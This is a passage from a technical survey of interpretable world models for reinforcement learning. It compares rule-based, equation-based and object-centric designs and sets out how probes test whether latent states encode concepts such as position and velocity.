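Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, introduced WorldCloner, whose transition is a list of learned rules. A rule for opening a door looks like this:

```
state precondition     agent at (3, 5), carrying the yellow key, door locked
action precondition    unlock
effect                 door: locked → unlocked
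```

The effect is the difference between the next state and the current one. The state precondition gives an interval for each numerical feature and a set of allowed values for each categorical feature, so a rule for walking right might apply in columns 1 to 4 and rows 1 to 5. A person can read every part of this transition. However, the MiniGrid simulator supplies the type, colour and position of every object, the agent's direction and inventory, and the state of each door, so WorldCloner doesn't learn these facts from images.

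After each step, the rule learner compares the observed change with its existing rules:

| What the comparison shows | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| A rule covers this state and action and predicts the right effect | Nothing |
| A rule has the right action and effect but doesn't cover this state | Widens the rule's intervals to include the state |
| A rule covers this state and action but predicts the wrong effect | Splits the rule's intervals, then covers the state with a new or widened rule |
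| No rule fits | Adds a rule for exactly this state |

Widening makes learning fast but can introduce errors. If the agent has stepped right from (1, 1) and from (4, 5), the widened rule covers a block of 20 cells, including any unvisited cell with a wall on its right. The error can then last until the agent walks into that wall.

Now suppose the yellow key stops working and a blue key opens the door instead. The agent follows its old policy and tries the yellow key, but the door stays locked. WorldCloner stops learning once it has mastered a task, and starts again when the same rule fails twice in a row. The old rule's preconditions match the state but its effect is wrong, so the learner splits the rule. The rule covered only one cell and one key, so the split leaves no cases for it to cover and the learner deletes it. The learner then adds a rule with the same preconditions and no effect.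 The rules for walking and turning do not change.

In imagined rollouts, the yellow key no longer leads to a reward, so the policy gradually uses it less. The model can't infer that the blue key works, so the agent has to find that out by trying it. A second new rule then records the result.

Balloch's thesis compares WorldCloner with two other agents. One is DreamerV2, the 2021 predecessor of DreamerV3, so the comparison doesn't show how a current Dreamer agent would do. The other is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that learns from real play without a world model. The table gives the number of real steps each agent needed after a change to reach 95 per cent of its final performance, averaged over three runs:

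| Change | WorldCloner | DreamerV2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 980,000 | 530,000 | 2,250,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless and opens a shortcut | 83,000 | Did not adapt | 139,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 1,070,000 | 1,050,000 | 2,080,000 |

DreamerV2 missed the shortcut even after 2.5 million further steps. Balloch's explanation is that the agent never stepped on the lava because the old route still worked, so its world model kept predicting harm, and its policy trained only on those predictions. WorldCloner trains its policy on 60 per cent real and 40 per cent imagined play, and it did not fully recover when the imagined share was larger. PPO also found the shortcut without rules, so the rules weren't necessary to find it, though they may explain WorldCloner's speed here.

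DreamerV2 needed fewer real steps than WorldCloner to adapt to the new key, but it needed 382 million policy updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.6 million. Although one observation can correct a rule, WorldCloner took 980,000 steps to adapt, which suggests that exploring and retraining the policy took most of the time. The comparison favours WorldCloner in one respect, because its rule learner received the true facts while DreamerV2 had to learn its own state representation.

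The rules predicted the next state almost perfectly after about 2,000 training steps in an empty grid. Balloch doesn't report errors over longer rollouts.

### Supplying the rules and learning to see

WorldCloner learns rules from given facts. The Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM), which *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* introduces, works the other way round: the designer writes the rules, and a network learns to recognise the facts in images. In one of the two test games, the agent has to step on a button to open a door and then reach a goal in the next room while avoiding lava. These are the main transition rules for a grid cell g:

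```
door in g, next step    =  door in g  AND NOT  agent on the button

agent in g, next step   =  (agent one cell back  AND  moving towards g  AND  g is free)
                           OR (agent in g  AND  the cell ahead is blocked)
```

The encoder gives each fact a value between 0 and 1. AND multiplies two values, and OR turns a and b into a + b − ab, so gradients can pass through the rules. Suppose "agent in cell 2" has a value of 0.9 and "obstacle in cell 3" has a value of 0.1. After a move to the right, "agent in cell 3" gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. If every cell ahead also has an obstacle value of 0.1, the correct cell's value drops to 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 after ten moves. Long rollouts therefore need an encoder whose values for the first frame are very close to 0 or 1.

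Each training sequence from this game has just three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. Individual cells have no labels. The rules provide the rest of the training signal. For example, every frame must contain exactly one agent, and the state that the rules predict must match the state that the encoder infers from the next frame.

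The encoder could satisfy some rules trivially. One rule is that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, with no door in the way, there must be a wall to its right. The encoder could satisfy this by predicting no agent anywhere. The researchers block the gradient through the "if" part so that the rule can change only the encoder's predictions about walls. Without this step, the average F1 score over all concepts in the first frame fell from 1.00 to 0.25. It fell to 0.63 without an entropy term that stops the values from settling at 0 or 1 too early.

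The main comparison is with LeWorldModel (LeWM), a neural world model that predicts the next latent state without reconstructing images. The researchers used a linear probe to read the concepts from its latent states. These are the F1 scores for the two things that change, the agent and the door:

| Model | First frame | 10 imagined steps | 40 imagined steps | 40 steps, trained on 50 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
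| CGWM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LeWM with one vector per cell | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| LeWM with one vector for the whole image | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first three columns are for models trained on 3,200 sequences. We should expect CGWM's score to stay constant, because in a deterministic game, correct rules applied to a correct state always give a correct next state. The more impressive result is that the network learned to recognise objects from so few labels. The encoder's design helped, since it processes each cell's 8 × 8 pixels separately and so doesn't have to learn where objects are. The rules and labels were not enough by themselves, as NeSy-MM, an earlier neurosymbolic model given the same rules and labels, scored only 0.51 for the agent and door in the first frame.

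CGWM plans by adjusting a sequence of actions through gradient ascent until the imagined rollout satisfies the goal. Given only the first frame, it solved 96.3 per cent of the test cases in the full game. In a version without lava, it solved every test case, while LeWM solved 37.8 per cent despite receiving a new frame every five steps.

The researchers then made the door open and close at every step once the agent had pressed the button. They gave CGWM new transition rules, and it solved 94.9 per cent of cases without retraining. LeWM solved 7.2 per cent, but it had received no information about the change. The result therefore shows how useful an editable transition can be, not that CGWM learns new dynamics better.

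### Extracting equations and regions from play

Few designers can write down every rule of an environment. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, present COMET, a tool that recovers the rules of an Atari game from the console's memory. It uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data. COMET first finds the memory bytes that match the positions of objects on the screen. It then looks for a formula that updates each of these bytes, and repeats the search for any new bytes in that formula. For the height of Pong's ball, this gives equations of the following kind:

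```
ball height on screen   =  a − 14
a, next step            =  a + b
```

Here a and b are two bytes of memory. GPT-4o, given the equations, correctly labelled b as the ball's vertical speed. Dillies and colleagues recorded about 8,000 steps of one person playing Pong, and did the same for Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. They checked the variables by changing them in memory. For instance, setting the ball's horizontal speed to zero should make it move straight up or down.

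One of the Pong rules, the one for the speed of the opponent's paddle, was wrong. The paddle moves towards the ball, so its speed equals the ball's vertical speed on most steps, and the regression returned this simpler formula instead of the true one. In a world model, if the paddle and ball started level, the formula would keep them level, so the opponent would never miss and the policy would get no examples of scoring. The same correlation between paddle and ball misled the SCoBots. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed during the search to see whether the paddle's speed changes with it, or asking a language model to choose the more plausible rule.

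COMET needs access to the game's hidden memory, so it can't learn a transition from a robot's camera. Dillies and colleagues give no error figures for rollouts. COMET's exact equations could still serve as a reference for testing other world models in these games. Programmers can also use them to rewrite the games for graphics processors, where early versions ran 30 to 100 times faster.

SWMPO, a method by Hernandez Cano and colleagues, gives a coarser description. It divides a continuous environment into regions with different dynamics, such as land and water, and represents them as the states of a finite-state machine. An overseer could see when the model switches regions, which would explain a sudden change in its predictions. But the method learns the regions from unlabelled, non-visual data, so someone still has to work out that region 2, for example, is water and check that this remains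 true on new data.

### Why a slot is not yet a concept

In an object-centric world model, the transition acts on one vector per object. Many such models find the objects by themselves, using vectors called slots. *Im-Promptu* (2023) describes Slot Attention, which starts with several interchangeable slots that compete for parts of the image over a few rounds. A decoder then turns each slot into a picture and a mask that determines where the picture is visible. The model is trained only to make the combined pictures reproduce the frame.

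The masks determine how much each slot's picture contributes to each pixel. Suppose the raw mask values at some pixel are 2 for the ball's slot, −1 for the paddle's and 0 for the background's. A softmax converts these values into weights of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11, so the pixel takes most of its colour from the ball's picture.

A transition can then predict how the slots change. In *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects* (2024), a graph neural network predicts the slots' next values and can account for interactions between objects, such as a ball hitting a paddle.

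In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2025) use slots in an agent called STICA. Each slot holds 16 categorical variables with 8 possible codes each, much like Dreamer's z. A transformer reads the history of all slots, actions and rewards and predicts each slot's next codes. A separate vector that never changes represents the static background, including the agent's own body, which leaves the slots free for things that move. They report that STICA learned faster and scored higher than leading earlier agents on Safety Gym, a set of simulated three-dimensional tasks seen in first person, and on a second benchmark with a fixed camera. STICA also has a new kind of policy and value network, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from the slots.

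The pictures and masks let a person see roughly what each slot stands for, but a slot is not a concept variable, because STICA's encoder outputs the slots in random order. Slot 3 may hold the ball in one frame and a paddle in the next. To train the transition, the method pairs each predicted slot with the most similar new one. This pairing tracks objects during training but doesn't name them, and it could swap two identical objects that pass close to each other with little effect on the loss.

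What each slot holds is also learned in training. If a paddle and its shadow always move together, one slot can hold both, and a large object may take up two slots. Even a slot that always holds the ball stores the ball's position and speed in 16 unnamed codes. To turn a slot into a concept, a designer would have to match its mask to labelled outlines, keep that match over time and then find out which codes encode the position.

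### Naming the objects with a few annotated frames

*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) presents OC-STORM, in which a person first marks the important objects in 6 to 12 frames of a game. In Pong, these are the two paddles and the ball. A frozen, pretrained segmentation network then tracks those objects through all other frames and outputs a vector for each object. With Cutie, the network that worked best, each vector has 2,048 numbers. The world model compresses each vector into 16 categorical variables and adds one more token for the whole image, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At every step, the model first combines information across tokens, then processes each token's history separately.

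Zhang and colleagues developed this method because reconstruction losses give more weight to large backgrounds than to small objects. In the visually complex game Hollow Knight, an ordinary world model reconstructed the scenery well but left out the player's character and the enemy. Another remedy is to add extra loss on the pixels around a small object.

They added object vectors to DreamerV3 and to STORM, a similar agent with a transformer in place of the RSSM, and tested them on 26 Atari games with 100,000 samples of play per game. Apart from Pong's raw scores, the figures are percentages on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 100:

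| | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with objects | STORM | STORM with objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, raw score | 8 | 13 | 18 | 21 |
| Mean of 26 games | 106.6 | 119.4 | 114.2 | 134.8 |
| Median of 26 games | 33.2 | 42.6 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| Mean of 13 games with reliably detected objects | 144.0 | 160.8 | 147.7 | 186.2 |
| Mean of the other 13 games | 69.2 | 78.0 | 80.8 | 83.4 |

One game, Krull, inflates the mean gain for STORM. The object vectors raised its score from 461 to 760 per cent of the human level, which accounts for 11.5 of the 20.6 points by which the mean rose. The median rose by only 1.3 points. Still, scores rose in 18 games and fell in 7, and STORM improved much more where the segmentation network could find all the relevant objects. With DreamerV3, Krull hardly changed and the median rose by 9.4 points, which is better evidence of a broad benefit. In Hollow Knight, where each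 test had only three runs, the object vectors also sped up learning and usually raised the final reward.

These scores measure how well the agent plays. They suggest that the object vectors helped the world model represent what matters, but they don't measure prediction error, such as how far the predicted ball is from the real one after 15 steps.

The annotations make only part of OC-STORM's state readable. We know which vector belongs to the ball, but not where in the vector's codes the ball's position and speed are stored. Zhang and colleagues also tried masks, which show directly where an object is. That version performed worse than the vectors, averaging 107.2 per cent, which was also below STORM without any object information. They blame the masks' low resolution and noise.

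The image token is also a residual channel. The reward head takes all the tokens as input, so it might predict a lost point from the image token without using the ball's vector.

### Four principles for physical world models

Position and speed are readable without any decoding if the transition works on them directly. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, give a formal condition for this:

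```
v( dyn(z) )  =  dyn_phys( v(z) )
```

Here z is the latent state, dyn is the model's transition, v reads the physical quantities from a latent state, and dyn_phys is the true law of motion. The condition requires that predicting the next latent state and then reading it gives the same result as reading the current state and then applying the physics. For example, if v reads a height of 10 metres and a steady falling speed of 2 metres per second, the true height half a second later is 9 metres. If v reads 9.4 metres from the model's predicted state, the transition doesn't follow the physics, even though the state is readable.

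They proposed four principles for meeting this condition and tested each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The baseline was an image encoder with a recurrent network, whose first few latent dimensions already had physical labels.

| Principle | What they changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Give separate parts of the latent state separate functions | Used one encoder for visual features and another for physical variables | Lower error in the predicted state, especially over long horizons |
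| Make the latent state respond to changes in the scene as the physical state would | Shifted the object in the image and required a matching shift in the latent state | Lower error on Lunar Lander, less effect on Cart Pole |
| Use every available label, including weak ones | Estimated speeds from labelled positions and trained on them too | Lower error at every horizon |
| Generate separate parts of the image separately | Replaced one decoder with three small ones | Fewer parameters but a worse image |

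The fourth principle is meant to make formal verification easier, since a small decoder is easier to analyse than a large one. The figures from Peper and colleagues don't really support their description of the image quality as comparable. On Cart Pole, the model had 28 per cent fewer parameters and 81 per cent more pixel error. On Lunar Lander, it had 78 per cent fewer parameters and 63 per cent more pixel error, and structural similarity to the real image fell from 0.87 to 0.63. The small decoders also received the exact physical state while the single decoder received the learned latent state, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the decoder.

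### Equations of motion with unknown constants

The same group built a full model on these ideas. In the Physically Interpretable World Model (PIWM) of Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, the designer supplies the equations of motion and training finds their constants. For a small racing car, the equations are:

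```
x  ←  x + v · cos(θ) · τ
y  ←  y + v · sin(θ) · τ
θ  ←  θ + (v / L) · tan(φ) · τ
v  ←  v + a · τ
```

The car is at (x, y) with heading θ and speed v. The action consists of a steering angle φ and an acceleration a, and τ is the length of a time step. The main unknown is L, the distance between the front and rear axles.

An error in one constant can add up over many steps. At 2 metres per second, with L = 0.5 metres, a steering angle of 10 degrees and steps of 0.1 seconds, the car turns by 4.0 degrees per step. If the model learns L = 0.55 metres instead, it predicts a turn of 3.7 degrees per step, and after 30 steps the predicted heading is wrong by 11 degrees. But a person can read L, measure the real car and correct the number, which nobody can do with a weight in a recurrent network.

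To imitate a rough sensor, Mao and colleagues draw 50 samples from an interval around a randomly shifted centre and train the encoder to match the average of the samples instead of the exact state. With a 10 per cent noise level on a track 10 metres wide, the interval is 1 metre wide and its centre can be off by up to half a metre. These random shifts cancel out over many frames, but if a real sensor always read 30 centimetres too far to the left, its error would not cancel and the model would learn it.

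They compared two ways of finding the physical state. In the one-stage version, a single encoder outputs the physical variables and a residual channel for the rest of the image. In the two-stage version, a second network computes the physical variables from the output of an ordinary image encoder. Each version used either continuous latent variables or a fixed set of 512 codes.

On Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the simulated Donkey Car, Mao and colleagues measured errors in the predicted physical state over 30 steps. The two-stage version with codes had the lowest and steadiest errors overall, although the continuous one-stage version came close and sometimes did better. Both beat an LSTM (a recurrent network) and a transformer trained without equations, whose errors grew quickly. The learned constants were close to the true ones on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Donkey Car has no known true values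 for comparison because its simulator uses more complicated physics than the four equations.

Making the states readable caused some loss of accuracy in control. Mao and colleagues tested this by passing the reconstructed images to the original controller. On Lunar Lander, using the two-stage version with codes, the controller still chose the right action in 91.5 per cent of cases with exact labels and 84.5 per cent at the highest noise level. They call the loss minimal, but a wrong action in about one case in six could matter a great deal during a landing. The continuous one-stage version did slightly better on this test in all three environments, although it was not the best at prediction.

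The controller was fixed, and no policy learned from PIWM's predictions. The tests therefore show that equations can support accurate rollouts, but not that an agent trained on those rollouts would do well. The tests also don't compare PIWM with a Dreamer agent. The published equations for Lunar Lander contain neither gravity nor contact with the ground, so the code is worth checking when reproducing that result.

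### Which environments each design suits

| Model | What a person can read | What the designer supplies | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCloner | All facts and rules | The true facts at every step | Small grids |
| CGWM | All concepts and rules | Complete rules and a few labels per sequence | Images of small grids |
| COMET | Equations for objects | Access to the game's memory | Pong and Freeway |
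| SWMPO | The current region, without a name | Non-visual data | Simulated continuous environments |
| STICA | A picture and mask for each slot | The number of slots | Simulated 2D and 3D tasks |
| OC-STORM | Which vector belongs to which object | 6 to 12 annotated frames and a segmentation network | 26 Atari games and Hollow Knight |
| PIWM | Physical state and constants | Equations and rough measurements | Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a simulated car |

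The most readable transitions come from the simplest environments. A small grid has few enough facts to list them all, and a car on an empty track follows a few equations. Only OC-STORM has broad results on Atari games from images, and its transition is still a neural network. None of these models ran on a physical robot in the tests described here.

Rules and equations that predict a single outcome struggle with randomness. Suppose sticky actions repeat the old command a quarter of the time and the agent changes its command at every step. A rule that always predicts the new move then gets all 16 moves of a rollout right only 1 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁶). Balloch suggests that rules with the same preconditions could share a probability distribution over effects, as for a lock that sometimes sticks, but he tested WorldCloner only in deterministic grids. With sticky actions, WorldCloner's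 alarm for changes in the environment would also go off often, since the chance of two failures in a row is one in 16. CGWM assumes a deterministic environment, and PIWM's equations give one next state. STICA and OC-STORM predict probabilities over codes, so they can represent several outcomes.

The models differ in a similar way in how they handle hidden information. WorldCloner receives all the facts, and CGWM assumes that a single image shows every concept. PIWM can calculate a speed from two consecutive states, but it has no memory of objects that have gone out of sight. STICA's transformer takes the whole history as input, and its first-person tests included objects that appear and disappear.

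A mixed transition could combine these strengths. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* proposes adding learned, continuous parts for whatever the rules leave out, but warns that incomplete rules may bring back reasoning shortcuts. In Pong, a designer could write equations for the ball's flight and its bounces off the walls, and use a network to predict probabilities for the opponent and the sticky actions. An overseer could then check the ball's path by hand, and any other error would have to come from the network or the encoder's positions.

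## Testing whether a concept is represented

If a concept variable is a single number, a tester can compare it with the true value on new data. Most of the designs described so far also have unlabelled parts, such as Dreamer's h and z, OC-STORM's object vectors or a residual channel. To check whether these parts represent a concept, a tester trains a probe, a small predictor that learns to output the concept from the model's frozen latent states. A concept is decodable if a probe predicts it well on new data.

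### Running a probe, step by step

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed DreamerV3 and two other models on three simulated control tasks. Their procedure is a good template:

1. Freeze the world model, so that training the probe can't change the states under test.
2. Run the model on recorded episodes and store each latent state with the true concept values. They recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task. The actions were random and included bursts of strong ones, so the data also covered fast movements.
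3. Put whole episodes into either the training set (80 per cent) or the test set. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if frame 57 were in the training set and frame 58 in the test set, a probe could score well by memorising.
4. Train a linear probe and a small nonlinear one for each concept. Their nonlinear probe had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units.
5. Compare the results with the controls described below.
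6. Report the error for each concept separately, in its own units if it has any, because an average can hide a concept that the model has lost.

Two details are easy to get wrong. For Dreamer's z, the probe received the probabilities of the codes instead of sampled codes, which avoids sampling noise. For angles, the probe predicted the sine and cosine, which were then combined, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same angle but very different numbers.

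A low score from a linear probe doesn't mean that the information is missing, because a nonlinear probe may still recover it. In a test without any learned model, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the true state of a cart and pole with a nonlinear function that loses no information. The linear probe did poorly, while the nonlinear probe recovered the state perfectly.

### Scores that allow for guessing

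For a continuous concept, the usual score is R²:

```
R²  =  1  −  Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²
```

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average true value in the test set. Suppose the ball's true heights in four frames are 40, 60, 80 and 100 pixels, and the probe predicts 45, 60, 75 and 100. The squared errors add up to 50. Always guessing the average, 70, would give 2,000, so R² is 1 − 50/2,000 = 0.975. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

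R² depends on how much the concept varies. If the four heights were 68, 69, 71 and 72, the same errors would give an R² of −4. Papers should therefore report the error in pixels alongside R².

Some studies report Pearson's correlation r instead, which ignores errors of scale and offset. A probe that always placed the ball 30 pixels too high would still have an r of 1. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports both r and the mean squared error for Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Linear probes for the agent's location had an r of 0.974 on the paper's own model and 0.977 on DINO-WM, a world model built on pretrained image features, but the mean squared error was 36 times as large on DINO-WM.

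For a yes-or-no concept, plain accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a concept is true in 900 of 1,000 test frames:

| Probe | Right when true | Right when false | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 50% |
| Has learned something | 870 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 93% | 78% |

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. The constant guess gets (100 + 0)/2 = 50 per cent, and the second probe gets (96.7 + 60)/2 ≈ 78 per cent. With k classes, a constant guess scores 1/k. Plain accuracy makes the two probes look almost equally good, which is why CBWM's 91.9 per cent is hard to interpret. Balanced accuracy can still be unreliable if the 100 "false" frames all come from two or three episodes, so the number of episodes per class is worth reporting too.

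### Controls

A shuffled-target control measures how well a probe performs when its training labels are unrelated to its inputs. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a probe on randomly reassigned labels and tested it on the correct ones. Such a probe can learn little beyond the typical label value. They divided each real probe's average error by the control's, so a score of 0 per cent is perfect and 100 per cent is no better than the control.

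Shuffling labels can also reveal a faulty split between training and test data. If a concept stays constant within an episode, a tester can give each episode a random label, then train and test the probe on those labels. If the probe predicts the test labels, it must be recognising episodes, which means that frames from the same episode are in both the training and test sets.

Probing an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the score is due to training. Networks with random weights often preserve much of their input, so a probe may find the ball in their states too. If R² is 0.95 for the trained model and 0.90 for the untrained one, training has only halved an error that was already small. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did not include this control, so their results don't show how much of the decodable information the models learned.

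The size of the probe matters because a large enough network could find the ball in the raw pixels, or in a latent state that merely stored the picture in another form. If only a large probe succeeds, the probe itself may be doing most of the computation needed to locate the ball. Comparing probes of several sizes, and running the same probes on raw frames, helps to show whether this is happening. Even a linear probe can overfit, since with 1,536 inputs it has 1,537 parameters and could fit a few hundred frames perfectly whatever their labels.

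A probe for velocity may need a window of several states, because some models encode each frame separately. For one such model, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the probe three consecutive latent states. But a window makes the task easier, because the probe can estimate velocity by subtracting successive positions. Dreamer's h is supposed to carry information from earlier frames, so the stricter test for Dreamer is to probe a single state.

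A probe can also succeed by using a different concept. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996, so a linear probe could predict the ball's height from the paddle's height alone with an R² of 0.99. The test set therefore needs plenty of frames in which the two heights differ, and the probe needs a separate score on those frames.

### Why imagined states need their own test

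Dreamer's actor and critic train on prior states, which the world model predicts without seeing new frames. A concept can be perfectly decodable from the posterior but no longer decodable ten steps into a rollout, so the tester has to repeat the probing on prior states, for example after 1, 5 and 15 steps. The rollout uses the actions from a recorded episode but none of its later frames, and the true concept values come from that episode.

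This test needs two more baselines. One copies the concept's value from the start of the rollout, which is hard to beat for concepts that rarely change. The other predicts the later value from the true starting state and the actions, which shows how predictable that value is. With sticky actions, for example, even a perfect model can't predict exactly where the paddle will be after 15 steps.

If the probe's score drops on imagined states, the information may be gone, or those states may encode it in a form absent from the probe's training data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider warn of the second possibility. To check, a tester can train a new probe on imagined states from the training episodes. If the new probe succeeds, the states do contain the information. The change of form could still harm reward prediction, because Dreamer's reward head, like the original probe, trains only on posterior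 states.

### What probes find in Dreamer's states

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of imagined states. It presents a variant of DreamerV3 for scenes with distracting backgrounds. An attention module, trained partly to predict the agent's actions, selects the image regions that enter the RSSM. A separate channel handles the rest of the image, and the model drops this channel during imagination.

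Their test environment, NoisyShape, shows a single shape on a random video frame. Each of the four actions moves the shape one step forward or back through either a cycle of four colours or a cycle of twelve forms (four shapes in three sizes each). The shape's position and the reward are random at every step. They recorded 500 episodes of random actions to train the probes and 200 more to test imagined rollouts. Each probe was a three-layer network that took the full RSSM state as input (1,536 numbers, 512 from h and 1,024 from z). The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for states inferred from real frames and then after 15 imagined steps. R2-Dreamer is a version of Dreamer without image reconstruction.

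| Model | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 25 | 25 | 33 |
| DreamerV3 | 99.9 → 99.7 | 69.4 → 29.0 | 98.9 → 87.5 |
| R2-Dreamer | 99.4 → 71.4 | 37.9 → 25.4 | 74.5 → 33.3 |
| STARWM | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.9 → 99.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

DreamerV3's result for colour is impressive, because after 15 random actions the starting colour is still correct only 25 per cent of the time, so the model must have tracked the changes. Its result for shape is worse than it looks. A shape changes only after several steps in the same direction, so copying the true starting shape would be right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the probe. Errors in the first state can't explain the fall to 29 per cent, since a perfect transition would have kept accuracy near 69 per cent. Either the transition lost the shape or the probe could no longer decode it.

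Position gives the opposite result. DreamerV3's states encoded it accurately, with a squared error of 0.006 against 0.071 for a constant guess (an R² of about 0.92). STARWM's error was 0.066, close to guessing. Position in NoisyShape is random at every step and useless for prediction, but Dreamer stores it because the decoder has to draw the shape in the right place. When Zhang and colleagues made the shape move in straight lines instead, STARWM kept its position through 15 imagined steps, so STARWM can store position when it is useful for prediction.

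These results come from three training runs per model in an environment designed to be distracting, and DreamerV3's accuracy for size varied a lot between runs. The protocol splits the data so that each class has the same share in both sets, but its description doesn't mention keeping each episode in a single set. The protocol also doesn't include an untrained network for comparison.

The tests by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the same size of RSSM state on much cleaner images. Across their three tasks and models, the nonlinear probes' errors for positions were between 0 and 7 per cent of the shuffled control's in most conditions. For velocities they were between 3 and 22 per cent, and clearly higher for models trained on images than for models trained on the true state. These are the velocity errors on CartPole, where the agent has to swing a pole upright by moving a cart. TD-MPC2 is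 an agent whose world model learns from rewards and its own later states, without reconstructing images:

| What the model receives | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Images | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Images and true velocities | 8.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| One image at a time, no memory | Not tested | 130.6% | 130.4% |

The last row confirms that models can't store a velocity that their inputs don't reveal. The third row is relevant to feeding concepts to Dreamer as extra inputs, because supplying the true velocities nearly eliminated the error in the other two models but hardly reduced it in DreamerV3. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that a mismatch between posterior and prior may be partly responsible, since only the posterior receives the velocities.

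Decodable concepts can still be spread over the whole state. In *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, Saldyt and Zand compared a DreamerV3 model's h with the true contents of Crafter scenes, such as wood or rock. They found this information in h, spread over many units. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which penalises the model for using many units at once, concentrated each material in a single variable and slightly lowered the reward. They measured correlations between single units and materials and did not train probes. Such correlations can miss a concept that only a combination of units reveals, so the result is better evidence about how Dreamer arranges information than about how much it stores.

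### Results from models that work differently

LeWorldModel (LeWM), by Maes and colleagues, encodes each frame as 192 numbers. Nonlinear probes predicted most positions well from this encoding. In Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.998 for the gripper's position, but only 0.213 for its rotation about the vertical axis and 0.386 for the joint velocities.

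The low figure for velocities is weak evidence about the complete model, since each encoding covers one frame while the predictor takes three. Surprisingly, DINO-WM reached 0.852 for joint velocities although it also encodes frames separately. Maes and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining on a vast number of images. The data may also have helped. Because a script controlled the arm, it may usually have been moving in the same direction whenever it was in a given pose, which would let a probe guess the velocity from the pose.

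*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren et al., 2026) examined distances between latent states instead of training probes. It compared each Cube frame with one frame in a similar physical state and one in a very different state. LeWM placed the different frame at least as close as the similar one in 45.5 per cent of comparisons, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The gripper's position may be almost perfectly decodable from these states, but the distances between them are a poor measure of how similar two situations are.

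Two studies of Dreamer have shown that probes decode positions more easily than velocities and that a decodable concept can disappear during imagination, although the second finding comes from one artificial environment. Both studies used a smaller RSSM than DreamerV3's default. The results on rotation and latent distances come from LeWM, which has no decoder. Dreamer's reconstruction loss might preserve a visible rotation better, but this is an inference.

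### Equal probe scores and very different success

In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give the strongest warning against relying on probes. They trained five versions of LeWM on Push-T. One lacked the regulariser that keeps the encodings spread out, and it collapsed, giving nearly the same encoding to every frame. The other four differed only in extra training losses. One such loss required the model to infer the action from two consecutive encodings, and another required it to predict a demonstrator's action from the encodings of the current frame and the goal.

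All versions used the same planner. It searches for the action sequence whose predicted final encoding is closest to the encoding of a picture of the goal. The first three score columns give the R² of linear probes:

| Version | State | Action | Action towards goal | Rank agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.03 | 2.0% |
| Plain LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
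| With action loss | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With action, goal, reward and value losses | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| With action and goal losses | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7% |

The probes detected the collapse immediately. Among the other four versions, no probe's R² varied by more than 0.03, while success rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. The most successful version had the highest or joint highest R² on every probe, but its lead of at most 0.02 did not indicate how much better it would perform.

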